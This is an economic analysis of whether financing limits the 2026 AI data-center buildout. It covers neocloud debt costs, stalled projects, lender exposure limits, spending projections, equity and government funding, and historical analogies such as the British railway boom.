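The squeeze was worst for neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. They have no older business whose profits could pay for construction, so they depend on lenders. Worldwide AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills 2026). But a few large deals can greatly change a monthly total, and big technology companies borrowed $67 billion in the weeks after late October.

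In October the yield on one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose above 15%. Yet *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of the company's debt carries interest of about 7%, because contracts with highly rated customers back it. Both kinds of debt pay for the same sort of data center. Part of the gap reflects timing, since CoreWeave agreed to the 7% earlier and the 15% is a current market yield. The rest suggests that lenders had money for projects with a trusted customer but were reluctant to rely on CoreWeave's own promise to repay.

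Lenders had reasons to doubt that CoreWeave would repay them. The company has $72 billion of liabilities and rents its data centers for 15 years or more, but its customers sign up for shorter periods. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that the company would miss payments. Suppose safe bonds yield 4% and lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default. A 15% yield then covers expected losses if the chance of default is about 18% a year, or almost two thirds over five years. Such calculations assume that the whole spread over safe bonds compensates for expected losses. If the true risk is lower, part of the spread reflects a shortage of willing lenders, but we can't tell how much from the price alone.

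The table lists cases of scarce money alongside cases with other causes. The cases come from Mills, Parekh's summaries of newspaper reports, Ma's *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (2026), and *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026) from the Korean news site iNews24.

| Builder | What happened in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, with about $11 billion committed | Money |
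| Firmus | Shelved a share sale that would have valued it above $30 billion | Money |
| Nebius | Had raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for five gigawatts | Money |
| SB Energy | Put a share sale on hold while needing $174 billion | Money, no finished data center |
| Oracle, New Mexico | About $18 billion of bank loans came under stress | Money, possible power delay |
| Nscale, West Virginia | Could lose a $45 billion contract with Anthropic if the project slips | Money, construction time |
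| Nscale, England | Microsoft withdrew as the main customer | Power |

None of these cases is a clear example of a project that had customers, equipment and power but failed only because it lacked money. Oracle warned its partners in September that power for the New Mexico site might come late, so the lenders may have been reacting to that risk. SB Energy has contracts worth $430 billion, but most are with OpenAI, which was having trouble raising money itself. Nebius comes closest, although a company planning several years of construction would not normally have all the money at the start.

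The strongest evidence of a real shortage comes from lenders. Ma reports that an executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg the bank was close to its lending limit for the technology sector. A bank in that position turns away sound projects along with weak ones.

### Power, permits and customers

More funding could not have saved Nscale's English site, because the grid is not expected to supply it until the 2030s. In the United States, the data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that officials blocked, during 2026. The reported count does not separate power and permit problems from funding problems, so it does not show which obstacle is most common. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, according to the *Financial Times*, and some regulators refused grid connections to projects that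 did not bring their own power.

The brokerage Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned American data centers were credible. If so, many of the unfunded projects would not have gone ahead on any financing terms, and their developers' complaints about scarce capital are weak evidence of how much viable construction the shortage prevented.

In late 2026, demand for computing power was "running well ahead of supply", according to Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone (AsiaOne, *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom*, 2026). Lenders worry more about whether customers will still pay this much in five years than about current demand.

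### The hyperscalers' position

Hausmann and his coauthors list four signs of a binding constraint, and the evidence on them is mixed for the hyperscalers. The price of credit had risen, but by too little to matter much. A company that borrows $1 billion for servers and repays it in equal yearly amounts over six years pays $210 million a year at 7% interest and $216 million at 8%, only 3% more. Oracle was renting out old chips for 20% more than before, so an extra percentage point of interest would not have made new ones unprofitable. At CoreWeave's 15%, the yearly payment rises to $264 million. Payments on buildings are more sensitive to interest rates. Over 25 years, going from 7% to 15% raises the yearly payment by 80%.

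The hyperscalers' construction did not follow the supply of credit either. While AI borrowing collapsed between June and September, the four largest hyperscalers spent 84% more than a year earlier. But as with the British railways, contracts signed when credit was easier to get may only be delaying the effect of tighter credit.

Companies also appear to have been working around the limits of the bond market. By Brill's figures, Amazon and Alphabet had borrowed about $71 billion in foreign currencies. Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide $63 billion to buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. Nvidia brought in the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing effort, according to Stan (2026), in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent*. Companies may also use such arrangements because they are cheap or flexible, but they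 would have less reason to if ordinary bonds were easy to sell.

The fourth sign is that the companies least dependent on outside money were doing best. Bank of America analysts thought capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects that suppliers had guaranteed. This sign is ambiguous, because large companies may also find it easier to get chips and power.

Some borrowers that had been considered strong were starting to look riskier. The rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit to negative at the end of October. Insurance against a default by Oracle, Broadcom or SpaceX had become as expensive as it usually is for risky borrowers, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *AI债务融资激增* (2026). Meta planned to raise money sooner, telling shareholders that it would be prudent to do so before other companies used up the available funding, but it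 had not cut its spending.

Finance was therefore probably the binding constraint for some neoclouds by late 2026, but not for the hyperscalers. The effect on total investment is limited, because xAI and the four neoclouds that Wachter and Wachter track invested only a tenth as much as the five hyperscalers in 2025. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, but a financially stronger owner could still run their chips. A lasting shortage of money at OpenAI would matter more, because many builders count on it as a customer.

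### How long spending can keep growing

The table projects spending forward from the $755 billion that the five companies studied by Wachter and Wachter were forecast to invest in 2026. In one path, spending doubles every year, as it nearly did between 2025 and 2026. In the other, it grows by 44% a year, the increase implied by their estimate for 2027. The percentages show each amount as a share of the $30 trillion that the world now saves in a year.

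| Year | Doubling | Share of current world saving | 44% growth | Share of current world saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 2.5% | $0.8 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 5% | $1.1 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $3.0 trillion | 10% | $1.6 trillion | 5% |
| 2029 | $6.0 trillion | 20% | $2.3 trillion | 8% |
| 2030 | $12.1 trillion | 40% | $3.3 trillion | 11% |
| 2031 | $24.2 trillion | 81% | $4.7 trillion | 16% |
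| 2032 | $48.3 trillion | 161% | $6.8 trillion | 23% |

Total US private fixed investment, which covers everything from houses to software, was about $5.5 trillion in 2026. The doubling path passes that amount in 2029 and the slower one in 2032. Both dates are the same if the paths start from the companies' newer plans of about $795 billion.

AI spending cannot keep doubling every year for long, however willing lenders are. In 2029 it would take 16% of the $37 trillion that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for world investment. In 2030 it would exceed the roughly $10 trillion that the world now saves each year after replacing worn-out capital. World saving will grow too, but not nearly fast enough to keep up, so the rest of the world's capital would have to shrink. In 2031 AI spending would be close to the $25 trillion that GATE's planner chose for 2025.

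Total saving looks large enough to fund the 44% path for the rest of this decade, but the bond market is a tighter limit. TMTPost's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Roman, chief executive of the bond investor Pimco, expects AI companies to need about $2 trillion of financing a year over the next five years. Roman compared this with a US bond market of $12 trillion, a figure that must refer to corporate bonds, since the federal government alone owes much more.

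Mills reports that debt now pays for about a third of AI capital spending. If that share stays the same, the five companies would borrow about $760 billion in 2029 on the 44% path and $2 trillion on the doubling path. American companies of all kinds sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, or almost $2.9 trillion at a yearly rate. The five companies' borrowing would equal about a quarter of today's annual bond sales on the slower path and 70% on the faster one.

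Most forecasters expect slower growth than on either path. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) reports that in August 2026 they expected hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2029, or roughly 3% of US GDP. S&P expects the five companies and SpaceX to spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030, while on the 44% path the five alone would spend $9.4 trillion. The research firm TrendForce is more optimistic about 2027. *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (Telecompaper) reports that TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to grow 60% that year, to over $1.5 trillion.

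Forecasts that spending will plateau deserve little confidence. According to PIMCO, analysts began 2026 expecting the five largest companies to spend about $480 billion and had raised that forecast to nearly $690 billion by the middle of the year. The companies later planned to spend even more.

### Why lenders might set the pace

Lenders limit how much they lend to any one borrower or industry. Suppose a fund with $10 billion can hold no more than 3% of its money in one company's debt. Once it owns $290 million of Alphabet's bonds, it can buy only another $10 million, however much interest Alphabet offers. When a company's existing lenders are near their limits, offering a higher interest rate attracts little new money from them, and the company has to find new lenders.

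Goldman Sachs estimated that the hyperscalers could add only about $510 billion of debt before owing as much as the big American banks, according to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's *AI债务泡沫要破了？* (2026). On the 44% path, with debt paying for a third of spending, they would reach that limit by early 2028. A Goldman bond trader also said that $25 billion of new AI bonds was now enough to strain the market, when it had previously taken more than $75 billion.

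Many separate loans also depend on the same few companies. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, sums this up as "Different deals, same customer." A fund that lends to three data centers rented by OpenAI has spread the risk of a construction failure, but not the risk that OpenAI cannot pay. Some analysts now treat AI debt as a separate category, which makes it easier for lenders to cap how much of it they hold.

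Lenders set many of these exposure limits and can raise them, and an investor who follows a bond index has to buy more AI debt as that debt's share of the index grows. Borrowers can also turn to infrastructure funds, which raised a record $221 billion in 2025 and could hold $3 trillion in assets by 2030, according to Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026). Exposure limits are therefore more likely to slow borrowing and make it more expensive than to stop it.

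A harder problem is that chips may lose value faster than borrowers repay their loans. For example, a company might borrow $800 million against $1 billion of chips that lose 25% of their value each year, and repay the loan in equal parts over eight years. After four years it would owe $400 million, but the chips would be worth only $316 million. The lender could keep the debt below the value of the chips by requiring repayment within four years, but repayments would then double from $100 million to $200 million a year, before interest. Some builders could not afford these payments until their data centers had more customers. Chips held their value much better than this during the shortage of 2026, but they may not continue to do so for the life of a loan.

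Revenue lags well behind spending. Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and that they will get no more than $3.6 trillion from AI customers. But much of the spending will come near the end of that period, and equipment installed in 2029 can still earn revenue in the 2030s. The comparison also leaves out what AI adds to existing businesses such as advertising. Even so, a shortfall of more than half is large enough to worry lenders. It would also make low returns the main limit on investment, as they were for British railways in 1848, and better access to credit cannot fix that problem.

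Professional lenders are divided, sometimes within the same firm. Roman, of Pimco, thinks AI borrowing will eventually become excessive, but he also called AI deals attractive and said Pimco would do more of them. Pimco's analysts consider the AI boom "far more financeable" than the 1990s telecommunications boom because the hyperscalers are much stronger companies. Brill, of Invesco, writes that the pace of construction depends partly on whether bond buyers remain willing to lend. Invesco is holding back money because it hopes to buy AI debt more cheaply as competition for capital grows.

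Both firms earn more on new loans when borrowers think money is scarce, but a panic would reduce the value of the bonds they already own. The chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia, whose chief executives have both warned that capital is scarce, have a different interest because they sell more chips when their customers can borrow easily.

TMTPost's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应* reports that Pimco found little sign that AI borrowing was pushing up the interest rate on US government debt. Pimco did find six cases in which a company sold bonds in larger amounts or earlier than expected, and its existing bonds then fell unusually far in price. These findings suggest that the world had enough saving, but that the buyers of these particular bonds could not take many more at once.

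A few forecasts connect funding directly to the growth of computing power. Gray expects the rising cost of capital to slow the buildout somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, predicts that the computing power used for the largest training runs will keep growing four- or fivefold a year until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that growth might slow sooner. Martens, in *The tension between AI and productivity*, extends the cost trends of 2016–2023 and finds that AI investment would reach 7% of world output in 2030 and an impossible 160% in 2035. The trend therefore has to end, but a shortage of electricity or customers could end it as easily as a shortage of money.

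### Revenue and new shares

AI companies could pay for more of their own expansion. Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue was almost 50% higher than in the previous quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow fivefold in a year, but growth has already begun to slow.

How much outside money the hyperscalers will need depends on whether their spending grows faster than their income. Their capital spending takes nearly all their operating cash flow, according to Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. Brill cites a projection that their earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation will grow by 30% a year until 2029. If their cash flow just covered $755 billion of spending in 2026 and grew at that rate, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2029. They would then need $0.6 trillion from outside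 investors that year, about 2% of current world saving, if spending grew by 44% a year, and $4.4 trillion if it doubled every year. Brill's own forecast that they will stop needing outside money by 2029 assumes that spending growth slows.

The hyperscalers had also begun to use their highly valued shares to raise money. Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of new shares, equal to about two thirds of its capital spending for the year, and Oracle planned to raise $20 billion from shares and bonds. Even after its record fall in October, Alphabet was worth over $3 trillion, so it could raise roughly $170 billion by issuing 5% more shares, two thirds of what Wachter and Wachter expect it to invest in 2027.

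Shareholders do not have to be repaid on a fixed date, so they are better suited than lenders to bear the risk that chips lose value quickly. But equity funding is cheapest while investors are optimistic. If AI revenue disappointed them, share prices would fall and lenders would pull back at the same time.

### Government backing and past mobilizations

A government could lend to AI builders or guarantee their debts. With a full guarantee, a neocloud that now borrows at 15% might borrow at close to the government's rate. The guarantee would also loosen lenders' limits on exposure to AI builders, because lenders would be relying on the government for repayment instead of the builder. It would not increase the economy's total saving, and taxpayers would bear the losses if the data centers failed.

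In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for data center borrowing and quickly withdrew the idea. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. Public opinion makes such support harder because more than 60% of Americans oppose new data centers in their area, according to a University of Pennsylvania poll that Parekh cites. State support does not guarantee enough money. Stan reports that banks in Saudi Arabia, where the government strongly promotes AI, could not fund all the planned projects.

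*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case that money will not be an obstacle. Aschenbrenner expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which is close to current estimates. He argued that much more was possible, noting that British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of a year's GDP and that the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP during the Second World War.

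The railway example supports him for a few years at most. Odlyzko's railway figures for 1843–1850 add up to 29% of a year's GDP, with a peak of 7.3% in one year. Today, 7.3% of US GDP would be $2.3 trillion. AI spending would reach that level in 2029 on the 44% path and pass it in 2028 on the doubling path. British investors stopped funding railways soon after spending peaked because the railways earned too little.

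Wartime borrowing was larger, but it relied on government powers that AI companies lack. The US government also entered the Second World War with much less debt relative to output than it has now. If Congress saw AI as a military emergency, it could redirect several trillion dollars a year, but private investors might not choose to invest as much.

### Better software

AI can also improve without more chips. In Davidson's model, software becomes 31% more efficient each year, so the same chip can do almost four times as much after five years. The model also assumes that a dollar buys 23% more computing power each year. If spending on chips stopped growing, these two trends would still make each year's purchases about eleven times as productive after five years. A shortage of finance would therefore make progress slower than it is today, but would not stop it.

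Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that advances in algorithms depend on having more of it. If so, a shortage of money for chips would eventually slow software progress too. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty, since AI could improve faster than it predicts if computing power is not a bottleneck.

Efficient software also affects how much money lenders will provide. Mills reports that some companies are cutting costs by switching to AI models that need less computing. They then pay data center owners less, which makes loans to those owners riskier. But people may find so many new uses for cheaper AI that total demand for computing rises. Lenders do not know which effect will be larger.

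Better software can replace only part of the capital needed for explosive growth. If the equipment that does one worker's job costs $15,000, improvement of 31% a year would bring the cost below $4,000 in five years. But an economy growing by 30% a year would still need more factories, power plants and housing, and would have to invest 35% of output even at a capital-output ratio of 1. Better software could therefore reduce the finance needed to reach highly capable AI, but explosive growth afterwards would still require a large increase in saving.

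### Faster lending decisions

AI may help investors decide more quickly. It can read contracts, estimate a project's costs and watch for signs of trouble, and Levine counts these among the main services finance provides. Cheaper checks would help small borrowers most, as the records of Hoare's Bank suggest, but would make little difference to a $27 billion bond sale like the one for Meta's Hyperion.

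Paperwork also does little to hold back large AI loans today. Lenders hesitate because they have reached their lending limits or cannot predict demand in the 2030s, and faster analysis solves neither problem. AI might help them see which of their loans depend on the same customer. A lender whose loans turned out to be less connected than it feared could lend more, but because there are so few large customers, many lenders would probably find that their loans are more connected than they feared.

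The speed of funding decisions would matter more in a takeoff. If computing capacity doubles every year, a six-month wait for funding leaves builders with 29% less capacity than they would otherwise have. In an economy growing by 30% a year, the same wait leaves the affected capital 12% smaller. A delay that stays at six months lowers the level of capacity but not its growth rate, so faster decisions would bring each stage of the buildout forward by a few months at most.
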